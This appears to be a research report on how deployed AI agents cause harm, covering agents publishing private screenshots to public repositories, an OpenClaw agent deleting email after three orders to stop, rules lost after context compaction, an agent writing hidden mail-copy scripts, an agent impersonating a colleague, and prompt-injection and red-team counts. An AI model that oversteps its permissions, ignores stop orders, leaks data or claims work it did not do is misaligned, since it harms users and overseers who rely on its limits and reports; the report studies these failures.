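In September 2026, the security company Glow reported a large leak that needed no attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, from developers at over 300 organisations. In each case Glow investigated, a developer had asked a coding agent to prove that a visual change worked, and the reviewers needed before-and-after screenshots. GitHub's upload feature for such screenshots works only in a web browser, while coding agents use the command line, so some agents put the screenshots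 in a public repository instead.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, running Opus 5, on a private Minesweeper repository. The agent reasoned that reviewers would not be able to see images stored there, "so I created a new public repo".

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of an internal billing system that showed a utility company's records. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a skill within a week. They published more than 1,000 images and screen recordings, and some of these revealed features that the company did not plan to release for weeks or months. About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the agent had found the tool itself.

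All three conditions came from ordinary work. The agent had access to a screen with private data, the user's request gave it a reason to share the picture, and the developer's GitHub account provided the channel. Wang and colleagues therefore classify the cause as unchecked authority.

A company could prevent these leaks in several ways. Using invented records on the test screen would have protected the utility company's data, but not the unreleased features. A private way to attach pictures from the command line would have removed the reason to use a public page. A ban on public repositories would have prevented the public uploads, but a company can enforce a ban only on accounts it controls, and in 93% of cases the images were in a repository under an employee's own username.

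*AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Glow recommends configuring agents so they cannot work unattended. This would help only if the developer noticed the word "public" in an approval prompt, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a much more obvious danger.

Glow's figures don't show how often such failures occur, because nobody knows how many agents handled similar requests safely. This was one of the nine rebuilt incidents that neither Codex nor Claude Code repeated, but there were only a few sessions, and they used different models from Glow's.

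Agents readily copy private information from images when a task involves passing something on. *VisualLeakBench* tested four commercial systems that can read images by asking them to take notes or send material to an outside party. In 78.8% of the cases with personal data, the systems copied the sensitive text into a tool call. This figure includes private notes, which are not leaks, so it measures how readily agents move data rather than how often the data reaches the wrong person.

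### The forum post at Meta

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta helped expose sensitive company and user data without moving any of it itself. The Information reported that an engineer had used the in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which Futurism says contained inaccurate information. For almost two hours, engineers without authorisation had access to the data.

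Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. A spokesperson said that no user data "was mishandled" and that the agent itself had made no technical changes. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues, so the bad advice may not have been the only cause.

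Zhang and Jiang write that the agent's forum post exposed operational data, as if the post had contained the data. According to the news reports and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*, however, the exposure followed when an employee acted on the post. The agent exceeded its scope by posting, but the same wrong answer could have done the same damage if the engineer had believed it and posted it. An approval step would therefore have prevented the incident only if the engineer had spotted the mistake. Kumar and colleagues have a separate category for cases where a person acts on an AI system's output, and 31 of the 36 records in that category involve realised harm.

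The engineers who gained access all worked for Meta, so "someone outside" has to mean anyone outside the group allowed to see the data. Zhang and Jiang call the limit of that group the owner's trust boundary. Forwarding an email to a given address may be routine for one company and a leak for another. Zhang and Jiang note that data-loss-prevention software, which looks for recognisable patterns such as personal details, misses information that is confidential only in context. A picture of an unreleased feature is an example, and Glow adds that scanners read text, not pixels.

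The Meta case is a debatable example of exfiltration. The data became available to the wrong people, but Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the access. The screenshots are a clearer case because at least one group of outsiders, Glow's researchers, saw them.

### Rarer than data loss, or less visible?

Disclosure was the most common outcome of the injections that researchers demonstrated on products, occurring in 44 of the 76 cases in Wang and colleagues' collection. Another 27 involved unauthorised changes to a system. But among the 72 incidents with realised harm, data loss was the most common outcome, with 32 cases. Disclosure accounted for 10, as did containment breaches, in which an agent gets out of the environment meant to hold it.

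Since only two of the 72 were prompt injections, at least eight of the ten disclosures happened in some other way. The 44 demonstrations show that injected agents can leak data, but we can't infer from them how many real leaks are missing from the collection.

Some are probably missing, because victims notice a deleted database much more easily than a copied one. The effect on the ranking depends on how large this difference is. Let r_loss be the fraction of data losses that end up in the collection and r_leak the fraction of disclosures that do. Then:

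true disclosures / true losses = (10 / 32) × (r_loss / r_leak)

If a loss is 3.2 times as likely as a disclosure to enter the collection, the two are equally common in reality. If a loss is more than 3.2 times as likely to enter, disclosures are more common.

The screenshots suggest that the ratio could easily be that high. They came to light because outsiders searched for them, and the manufacturer's images were still online when Glow made contact. That one search found more than 300 affected organisations, compared with 32 data losses in the whole collection. The comparison is somewhat unfair. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, would count a campaign with many victims as one record. Outsiders also can't search the web for deleted databases in the same way, and many companies may have quietly restored one from a backup.

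Other scans have found exposed data on a similar or larger scale. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) cites the company GitGuardian's finding that AI-assisted code changes leaked credentials at about twice the rate of human developers' changes in 2025. Neither result counts agent incidents, since a person may have chosen to publish the app or approved the code, but both show that many leaks can stay public before anyone reports them.

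Other pressures make leaks more likely to become public. Security companies have a commercial reason to search for leaks and publicise them, while few people look for other companies' deleted databases. Laws can also force a company to reveal a breach, and Kumar and colleagues note that legal requirements skew the contents of VCDB, a database of disclosed breaches. But a company can only disclose a leak it knows about, and most of the organisations in Glow's report seem not to have known about theirs.

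For accidental exposure, then, the count of 10 is best read as a minimum, and disclosure may well be as common as data loss. Evidence about theft is much scarcer. Scans of public pages cannot detect data sent straight to an attacker's server, as it would have been in EchoLeak, so they are little help in estimating how often such thefts succeed.

Companies that run agents could measure both outcomes by checking a random sample of sessions for destroyed data and for data sent to the wrong people. Complete logs would record copies as well as deletions, so disclosures would be almost as easy to detect as losses. If disclosures seem rarer mainly because they are harder to notice, the sample should contain far more than 10 disclosures for every 32 losses.

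## Compounding errors

A compounding error develops over time, unlike a deletion or a leak, which happens at one moment, and the first mistake may do no damage. These errors have more time to develop in tasks that run for hours than in tasks that take a minute.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which have to succeed, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others. Then:

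P(success) = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The chance of success drops below half after 69 steps in the first case and after 693 in the second, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long.

Real agents depart from this model because they notice and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they matter, the formula becomes:

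P(success) = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n

With p at 99% and half of the errors repaired, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%.

Errors are also correlated, since one false belief can cause many of them. If one session in ten starts from a false belief that causes errors in 10% of its steps, and the other nine run perfectly, the average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of 100-step tasks now succeed. The sessions with the false belief average about ten errors each.

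Even a corrected formula gives the chance that an agent finishes a task, not the chance that it avoids harm. Many errors do no harm, and a failed task often wastes only time. An agent that gives up on auth.ts after a hundred steps has failed, but it may not have touched the live site.

### How often agents repair their mistakes

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often and how quickly agents fixed their own errors in 1,259 recorded sessions on desktop programs and websites. Two models marked the errors, and three researchers checked the marks. The agents fixed 725 of the 1,403 errors without help. The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, though the slowest took 78. In one session, an agent searching for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed at the next step and had reopened the airline's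 site three steps later.

Weaker models recover from fewer of their errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks of long tool-calling tasks. The model made errors in 79% of sessions on one benchmark and 96% on the other, and it recovered from only 18.7% of its faulty steps.

The table puts these repair rates into the formula, assuming a 100-step task in which 1% of steps go wrong. The tasks differed between rows, so the table shows how much repair can matter but can't be used to rank the agents.

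| Agent and tasks | Errors repaired | Implied success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B, tool-calling tasks | 18.7% | 44% |
| GPT-5, websites | 32.8% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 45.6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 65.9% | 71% |

Partial repair seems to help little. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Hard tasks may cause more errors and make them harder to fix, so repair may not explain the whole difference in completion rates. The 21% also means that agents can often finish a task without repairing their errors.

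### How a small mistake grows

Repair works less well when the mistake is a false belief. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026; not the team that rebuilt the Replit incident) describes a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for Alex to reply.

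A wrong assumption stays in an agent's notes, plans or half-finished files, and later steps reuse it as if it were correct. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this pattern "history error accumulation". The agent tends to patch the latest symptom instead of rechecking the assumption, so its work can be consistent and still wrong.

Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read the full records of 95 failed multi-agent sessions from two datasets and identify the earliest mistake that led to each failure. In the 88 sessions from the larger dataset, that mistake typically came 18% of the way through. In 68 of the 95 sessions, evidence against the mistake appeared before the end, such as a web page that contradicted the agent's belief, but agents acted on it in only 7.

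Agents responded to a problem in 34 sessions, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but not the underlying belief, so the agent got stuck again in a slightly different way. Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough to fix the error in 35 of the 95 sessions. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it after being reset.

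Mistakes also pass between agents. In ten sessions, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the specialist agents answered the wrong question. An agent that checks the answer against the same faulty description will approve it. Faults in ordinary software can also start a chain of errors. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults in agent software and found that weak error handling and sparse logs often hid the cause. For example, an incorrect date conversion can give the model a wrong time with no error message or other obvious sign of the mistake.

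These results look much worse than Duan and colleagues' repair rates, partly because Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failures, which excludes sessions in which the agent fixed its mistake and finished. Their evidence also depends on a model's reading of the records, and no human annotator has systematically checked that reading. The two studies are still compatible if agents are fairly good at fixing slips that show up on the screen, such as text in the wrong field, and much worse at questioning a belief that their own plan depends on.

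### The deleted inbox

An error can also begin when the harness compresses a long session. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using the AI assistant OpenClaw to sort email. She had told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The assistant had followed this routine for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to fill the context window, so the harness replaced the conversation with a summary. According to Yue, the instruction was lost at that point.

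The agent then began deleting old emails in bulk. A screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing, then told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It continued, and one of its commands included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". The agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time Yue ran to the computer and shut down the processes by hand.

The lost instruction can explain why the deletions started, but not why they continued after three orders to stop. Either the model ignored those orders or the harness did not deliver them in time, and the screenshot does not show which. Yue was also unsure why the deletions started. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the assistant's files and thought she might have missed one.

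Experiments make Yue's explanation plausible. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked for something the rule prohibited. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was in the prompt. After the context was compressed into a summary once, they broke it in 30% of sessions, with rates from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Chen also edited the summary for one model. That model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen put it back. Chen used very short summaries and made the forbidden request soon afterwards, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

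The same kind of loss occurs in longer, more realistic tasks. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran recent models on software projects with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary of the conversation omitted about one rule, and after ten rounds of summarizing about two were missing. For the models with the largest context windows, summarizing earlier and more often had little effect on task scores. The agent could recover the goal and its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A benchmark that scores only the finished work would therefore miss the problem. In real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone were dropped from summaries about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

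An agent that loses a rule does not always break it. Chen examined 81 compressed sessions more closely and found that the summary had dropped the rule in 63. Agents broke the rule in only 40% of those 63, even though every session included a request for the forbidden act. In ordinary use, an agent may never have a reason to do what the lost rule prohibited. Yue's agent did have a reason, because deleting old email was the obvious next step once it had a list of what to delete.

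After the incident, the assistant apologised and reported that it had saved a memory entry with a rule requiring explicit approval. That may not be enough, because in a smaller test by Chen, compression raised violations by 45 percentage points when the rule was a memory entry and by 50 when it was an instruction from the user. Compression did not raise violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness kept intact. Yue's task needed only read access to email, and a summary cannot remove a limit that the mail server enforces.

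An agent can also lose track of its task when the summary is correct. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) describes an agent that OpenAI was training in October 2026. Its task was to write a document about health and fitness, and the summary included this correctly. But after the compression, the agent searched for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it found none, it assumed that a colleague had rebuilt the environment, and it wrote scripts to send hidden copies of outgoing mail to an extra address. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the scripts never ran.

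### The $2,400 cloud bill

Harm can also grow after an agent has stopped working. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of GitHub issues, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent did not check the size of the data, the prices or what the developer already had. Without warning the developer, it chose a database that cost $375 a month and created unnecessary duplicates of other services. Six months later, the developer found a bill of $2,400 for a setup that should have cost about $30.

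Most of the bill's growth came from time rather than further decisions, although it resembles a compounding error in that a small oversight became a large loss. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether stopping the agent immediately after its first mistake would have prevented the harm that followed. No email would have disappeared if Yue's agent had stopped when it lost the instruction, but the monthly charges would have continued even if Claude Code had stopped as soon as it created the database.

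By this test, the database counts as harm within granted permissions, because it was one unchecked decision with a running cost. The duplicates are harder to classify, because the agent may have created them one after another on the same false assumption that the developer had nothing in place. But they account for at most about $150 of the loss, since six months of the database cost $2,250. A spending alert in the first month would have limited the damage in either case.

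### Why catalogues show so few

Wang and colleagues label only 2 of the 199 incidents they considered for rebuilding (about 1%) as "failure escalation", and both involve coding agents. The label covers only cases in which an agent's attempt to recover from an error escalated into the harm, so the 1% leaves out other compounding errors, such as a false assumption carried forward, a lost instruction or a garbled handover between agents.

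Those cases fall under other categories because the rule is to choose the cause nearest the harmful decision. Yue's agent acted against an explicit instruction, so the deletion counts as exceeding scope. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) likewise attributes the loss to an agent that ignored a user's safety rule. The DataTalks.Club deletion is labeled "wrong target", although the agent had earlier replaced the current state file with an old one. If the agent had stopped after that swap, the course platform would have survived.

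The failed sessions that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied give a rough idea of how many compounding errors the rule could hide. In 88 of them, human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues found an earlier origin in 37 of the 88, or 42%. Wang and colleagues' collection has 87 incidents under wrong target, unchecked authority, goal overreach and instruction disregard. If 42% of those also had an earlier origin, about 37 more incidents would involve a compounding error, and the share would rise from 1% to about 20%. This is only an illustration, since the 88 sessions were failed attempts to answer research questions and nearly all of them harmed nobody.

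Public reports usually leave out the hours before the harmful command, which makes the early mistake hard to find. Both deletions would look like single bad commands if Grigorev and Yue had not published unusually detailed accounts. Many compounding errors, such as an agent waiting 81 turns for a reply, are never reported as incidents.

The low count therefore mostly reflects the labelling, but that doesn't mean compounding errors cause most of the harm. In Wang and colleagues' rebuilds, the median session lasted 3 to 12 turns, and all five models still caused harm. Much of the reported harm evidently doesn't require a long chain of mistakes. But sessions this short can't show what happens after several hours, and three rebuilds reproduced the reported harm only once the agent had more turns.

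Developers with complete logs could measure how often errors compound by recording, for each incident, the first mistake that contributed to the harm and the action that caused it. If these are usually the same step, compounding errors are rare, but if they are often far apart, compounding is a common cause that the current labels don't capture.

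## What incident databases count

Most of the complete logs are private, so rankings of agent failures are usually based on public reports. The collections most relevant to agents are the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues considered for rebuilding, the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry, and 547 failures of coding agents that Al Hasan and Biswas found in GitHub issues. Their rankings differ, largely because each collection has its own rule for what to include.

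### How a report gets in

Wang and colleagues had AI agents search the web in six rounds, which produced 253 reports. Another agent then compared each report with the most detailed source it could open, such as the company's account. It corrected 76 reports, usually by changing a number, a date or a model name. It could not confirm seven, and two conflicted with their sources. In one of those two, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to the headline, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that the cause was human error. That left 244 verified incidents. The researchers kept the 199 in which the agent's own choice caused the harm, the agent's owner was not malicious, and recreating the incident would not require training a model.

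Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, threat reports, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. The curators add an event to the registry only if they have retrieved a source for it and quoted a sentence from that source. The quote shows that someone made the claim, but doesn't confirm every detail. The registry is broader than Wang and colleagues' collection. It goes back to 2022 and includes cases where the AI system was only the target, as well as 44 records of physical systems that don't use generative AI.

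Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 issues filed against 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues looked relevant, leaving 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of those as safety failures. The study covers only unintended harm during ordinary use, so its results exclude prompt injection, however common it is.

### Attacks and accidents

Wang and colleagues collected 199 incidents. Of these, 72 caused realised harm, 89 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, 28 come from developers' own evaluations, and 10 are attack campaigns described in threat reports. Prompt injection is the most common cause overall, with 82 incidents (41%), but 76 of those are demonstrations. Only 2 are among the 72 incidents with realised harm, where prompt injection ranks close to last as a cause. An attacker was present in 88 of the 89 demonstrations and absent from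 62 of the 72 incidents with realised harm.

The registry shows a similar split between demonstrations and harm:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, attempt or misuse seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The numbers in the last two rows are low partly because of how the categories are defined. A researcher who reports a flaw responsibly usually does so before anyone has exploited it, so the figure of 2 in 199 is weak evidence of how dangerous the flaws were. A count of disclosures is therefore a poor measure of the number of victims.

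Attackers account for a larger share of incidents in the registry than in Wang and colleagues' collection. Of the registry's 184 records with realised harm, 87 (47%) are safety failures, slightly fewer than attacks and misuse. The registry records most comparable to Wang and colleagues' are those in which a generative AI agent itself acted. No attacker was involved in 34 of those 81 records (42%), compared with 86% of the 72 in Wang and colleagues' collection.

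Some of this gap comes from the entry rules. The registry includes deliberate misuse, which Wang and colleagues leave out, and it treats attack campaigns as ordinary records. The period covered also matters. Among Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents, 50 of the 63 first reported in 2025 involved an attacker, but only 59 of the 136 from the first ten months of 2026 did. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. The same collection compiled at the end of 2025 would have shown attacks far ahead.

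A fourth count falls between these two. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, sorted 7,246 public records with the help of a language model and verified 344 cases that mattered to businesses. Of these, 188 (55%) involved no outside attacker. This is weak support because the security company Cyera published the count and its researchers were looking specifically for damage done by agents. The three categories they describe also add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither the 344 nor the 188.

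Accidents make up between about two fifths and almost nine tenths of the realised harm, depending largely on whether deliberate misuse is counted and which period is covered. Even the lowest share is too high for a team to plan only for attackers.

### Mapping the causes onto the five failures

Wang and colleagues use their own set of causes. The table assigns their causes for the 72 incidents with realised harm to the five failures compared here. This mapping is this report's own, and they might assign some causes differently.

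| Failure | Causes in Wang and colleagues' scheme | Incidents (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm within granted permissions | Wrong target (23), unchecked authority (21) | 44 (61%) |
| Exceeding scope | Goal overreach (10), instruction disregard (7) | 17 (24%) |
| Prompt injection | Untrusted instruction | 2 (3%) |
| Compounding error | Failure escalation | 0 to 2 |
| Data exfiltration | None, because it is an outcome | 10 disclosures, from any cause |

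The first three rows cover 63 incidents. The other nine incidents are divided among malicious components, false statements that someone relied on, agents that someone persuaded to do something harmful, and failed recoveries from an error. Wang and colleagues don't publish that breakdown. The whole collection has only two failed recoveries, so the row for compounding errors can't exceed two.

The order of the top two rows is less secure than the gap suggests, because some cases of unchecked authority could also be classed as exceeding scope. For example, the agents that published internal screenshots did roughly what developers had asked, but arguably no reasonable developer had authorised publication. If 14 of the 21 cases of unchecked authority belonged under exceeding scope, exceeding scope would lead by 31 to 30. Labelling errors add to the doubt, since the model that relabelled the 72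 incidents assigned a different cause to 17 of them.

Prompt injection ranks low wherever that border is drawn. The original labels and the relabelling differ in only six incidents on whether an attacker was present. Even if all six were attacks that the original labels missed, attacks of every kind would account for 16 of the 72 incidents.

Exceeding scope is the most common failure in the 547 incidents Al Hasan and Biswas collected from GitHub issues, with 221 (40%) involving a violated constraint or instruction. Next are destructive operations (134), bypassing an access control or permission boundary (100), contextual forgetting (89) and deception (86), which here means claiming to have done something without evidence of having done it. An incident can have several labels, so an agent that deletes a folder it was told to leave alone would count as both a constraint violation and a destructive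 operation.

Part of the difference may come from who files the reports. Users have an obvious complaint to send to the developer when an agent ignores their explicit rule, but if they pointed the agent at the wrong database, they may blame themselves, as Grigorev did after the DataTalks.Club deletion, and never open an issue. Neither collection shows how large this effect is.

The GitHub data also suggests that compounding errors are undercounted. Contextual forgetting, in which agents lose track of the state of a project or of rules set earlier in the session, appears in 16% of the GitHub incidents. Failure escalation makes up 1% of Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents. The two categories are not equivalent, and forgetting a rule doesn't always start a chain of errors. Still, the GitHub data, which allows several labels per incident, includes many more early mistakes than Wang and colleagues'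 data, which records only the nearest cause. The monthly count of contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that larger context windows may have helped, but they could not check because most issues don't consistently state the model version.

Of the 547 incidents, 326 (about 60%) were rated high (176) or critical (150) in severity. The scale measures damage to a developer's project and the effort to repair it, and one incident rated critical was a $2,400 cloud bill. People rarely file an issue about a trivial mistake, so severe failures surely make up less than 60% of all failures.

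### Harm rates by cause

Wang and colleagues' rebuilds give rates instead of counts. For each cause, the table shows the lowest and highest rates at which the five models did harm when the hazard was present.

| Cause | Rebuilds | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious component | 13 | 49% to 73% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% to 44% |
| Goal overreach | 9 | 21% to 45% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 17% to 21% |
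| Prompt injection | 43 | 0% to 28% |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | 0% to 30% |
| Fabrication | 4 | 0% to 20% |
| Failure escalation | 2 | 0% to 17% |
| Manipulation in conversation | 2 | 0% |

On all five models, harm was more common without an attacker than with prompt injection, but this pattern doesn't hold for attacks in general. Compared with all 60 rebuilds that had an attacker, harm was more common without one on only two models: GPT-5.6-luna (20% without an attacker, 16% with one) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (26% and 13%). It was slightly less common without an attacker on GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and clearly less common on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (29% and 37%). Malicious components account for the difference between the two comparisons.

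Acting on the wrong target is the most common cause of realised harm in the collection, yet agents made this mistake in only about a fifth of sessions. The most likely explanation is that the hazard is common. Many companies have a test system that shares something with the live one, while few users install a malicious skill on any given day. These cases may also be reported more often because the losses are visible. The rebuilds can't distinguish between the two explanations.

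Models differ most clearly on incidents in which the agent disregarded a rule. In the eight rebuilds of those incidents, neither GPT model caused harm in any session, while the other three models did so in 23% to 30% of sessions. Each cause has so few rebuilds that the results depend heavily on the choice of incidents. Cause explains only 18% of the variation in harm rates between rebuilds, so two incidents with the same cause can have very different rates.

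### Who publishes and what goes unseen

None of these collections records how much people used agents. Bug fixing and setup tasks account for more than 65% of Al Hasan and Biswas's incidents, but they may also make up much of what people ask coding agents to do. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to wider use of coding agents. If use grew as fast as incidents did, the risk per session did not rise.

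A few publishers also have a large effect on the Agent Incident Registry's counts, which its website says "track who publishes, not who gets attacked." Of the registry's 336 records where a generative AI agent acted, 75 come from a single independent research site, embracethered.com. None of those 75 involved realised harm, and excluding them raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%. The ten largest publishers together supplied 170 of the 336 records but only 14 of the 81 with realised harm, and excluding all ten raises the share to 40%. One researcher with a productive year can therefore change which threat looks like the main one.

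Openness similarly affects how often vendors appear. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents and OpenAI's in 50, compared with 22 for Google's. The Anthropic and OpenAI totals include incidents that the companies disclosed from their own evaluations. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute Claude Code's dominance of the GitHub issues to its popularity and busy issue tracker.

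The press favours dramatic stories and can blame an agent for a human mistake, as the Swedish television case shows. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by looking for better sources, and only 29 of their 199 incidents rest on news reports alone. They can correct published stories this way, but not find incidents that no outlet reported. English-language searches narrow the record further, at least in the registry.

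The harder problem is harm that nobody notices. Destroyed data outnumbers leaked data by about three to one in three of the collections:

- Wang and colleagues: 32 data losses and 10 disclosures.
- Al Hasan and Biswas: 134 destructive operations and 44 leaks of secrets.
- Halamish and Tokarev: 65 deletions and 22 exposures of data or secrets.

This agreement is weak evidence that leaks are actually rarer, because all three collections are biased towards visible losses and include some of the same incidents. Halamish and Tokarev themselves suspect that exposures are heavily underreported.

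Commercial interests could bias the counts in either direction. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which might be expected to lead them to emphasise attackers. This makes their finding that 87 of 92 safety failures caused realised harm somewhat more credible. But vendors such as Cyera also sell protection against accidents. The check on the registry's labels was also limited, because the second reviewer could see the first reviewer's decisions.

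### Which conclusions survive

There are 44 incidents of harm within granted permissions, 17 of exceeding scope, and 2 of prompt injection. If prompt injection were actually as common as harm within granted permissions, the latter would have to be 22 times as likely to become public to explain these counts. For exceeding scope, the factor is 8.5. Press interest alone is unlikely to produce a bias that large, but theft through prompt injection might if it goes unnoticed. The low count is therefore good evidence that prompt injection has few documented victims, but weaker evidence that it has few victims overall.

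The evidence for harm without an attacker is stronger. The web searches, the registry and users' own bug reports all document many such losses. Attacks missing from these collections would not undo those losses, but they could change the share of harm that accidents cause, and the collections already disagree about that share.

The evidence for ranking harm within granted permissions above exceeding scope is much weaker. The order depends on which category includes unchecked authority, and the GitHub issues suggest the opposite order. Compounding errors cannot be ranked because the single-cause labels are too narrow. Without exposure data, none of these counts can show which failure is most likely in a given session.

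### What general databases leave unrecorded

Larger databases cover AI of every kind. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents by March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. The OECD runs an automated monitor of news stories, and AIAAIC collects incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) notes that all three rely on public news reports but define "harm" and "incident" differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that some definitions include harm that could have happened and others exclude it.

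The OECD monitor's totals are hard to use for measuring agent failures because a single record may represent a laboratory result or problems at many companies. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit* (2026) describes a research finding that desktop agents often delete databases or disable firewalls while pursuing a task, and classes this as realised harm although it names no victim. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025) is one record based on a report by the company SailPoint, which found that 80% of companies using agents had seen unexpected behaviour.

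In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that rebuilt the Replit incident, tried to extract the agent incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. One database had 20 entries with "agent" in the title and the other had 16. Only six incidents appeared in both, so a count from either alone would have missed many of the rest.

The team's final set contains 695 incidents, but its definition of an agent is broad, and a person was involved at every step in 453 of them. The most common problem, found in 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated. This label covers more than exceeding scope, and includes an image editor that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional photograph. It applies to 91 of the 242 incidents where the agent acted more independently. Collections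 also label the same event differently. This one gives the Replit deletion as an example of "insufficient control", while OWASP lists it under "rogue agents".

Reports rarely include whether the agent needed approval, whether it was running in the background or how far its actions could reach, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues compared the general databases and found that none requires a full description of how an agent failed, although the AI Incident Database has optional fields for causes and autonomy. They designed their own registry to fill this gap, but the sources often lack the information. The agent's tool access is listed as unknown in all 487 records, and 390 sources do not include whether a safeguard worked. Without knowing what the agent was permitted to do and what the user had asked for, nobody can reliably tell whether it caused harm within its granted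 permissions or exceeded its scope.

Pustozerova and colleagues propose that reports of security incidents should include the tools available to an agent, the tools it used, the identity behind each tool call, and how much autonomy the agent had at each point. Legally required reports won't necessarily include this information. The EU's AI Act requires logs for some systems but doesn't specify fields for tool calls or delegation. Its duty to report serious incidents applies to a flaw like EchoLeak only if the flaw causes harm that the Act covers.

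## What red-team reports and bug bounties find

Incident databases depend on somebody noticing a loss and reporting it. Red teams and bug hunters look for weaknesses before anyone has lost anything, so they can find ways to steal data without the victim noticing. But a red team keeps trying to make an agent fail until it succeeds or runs out of time, so a success shows that the agent can fail in that way, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

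Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports that a security audit of OpenClaw, shortly after its launch in January 2026, identified 512 vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that somebody might exploit. Within the first week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking access keys and other credentials. Leaking live credentials is much closer to harm than having a vulnerability, although the figure doesn't show how many keys anyone stole.

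### A year of attacks on deployed agents

Microsoft's AI Red Team published its first list of agent failures in April 2025, based mostly on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. The June 2026 update draws on twelve months of planned attacks against deployed agents. Testers exploited bypasses of human approval more consistently than any other failure. Prompt injection through external content was the most reliable way in.

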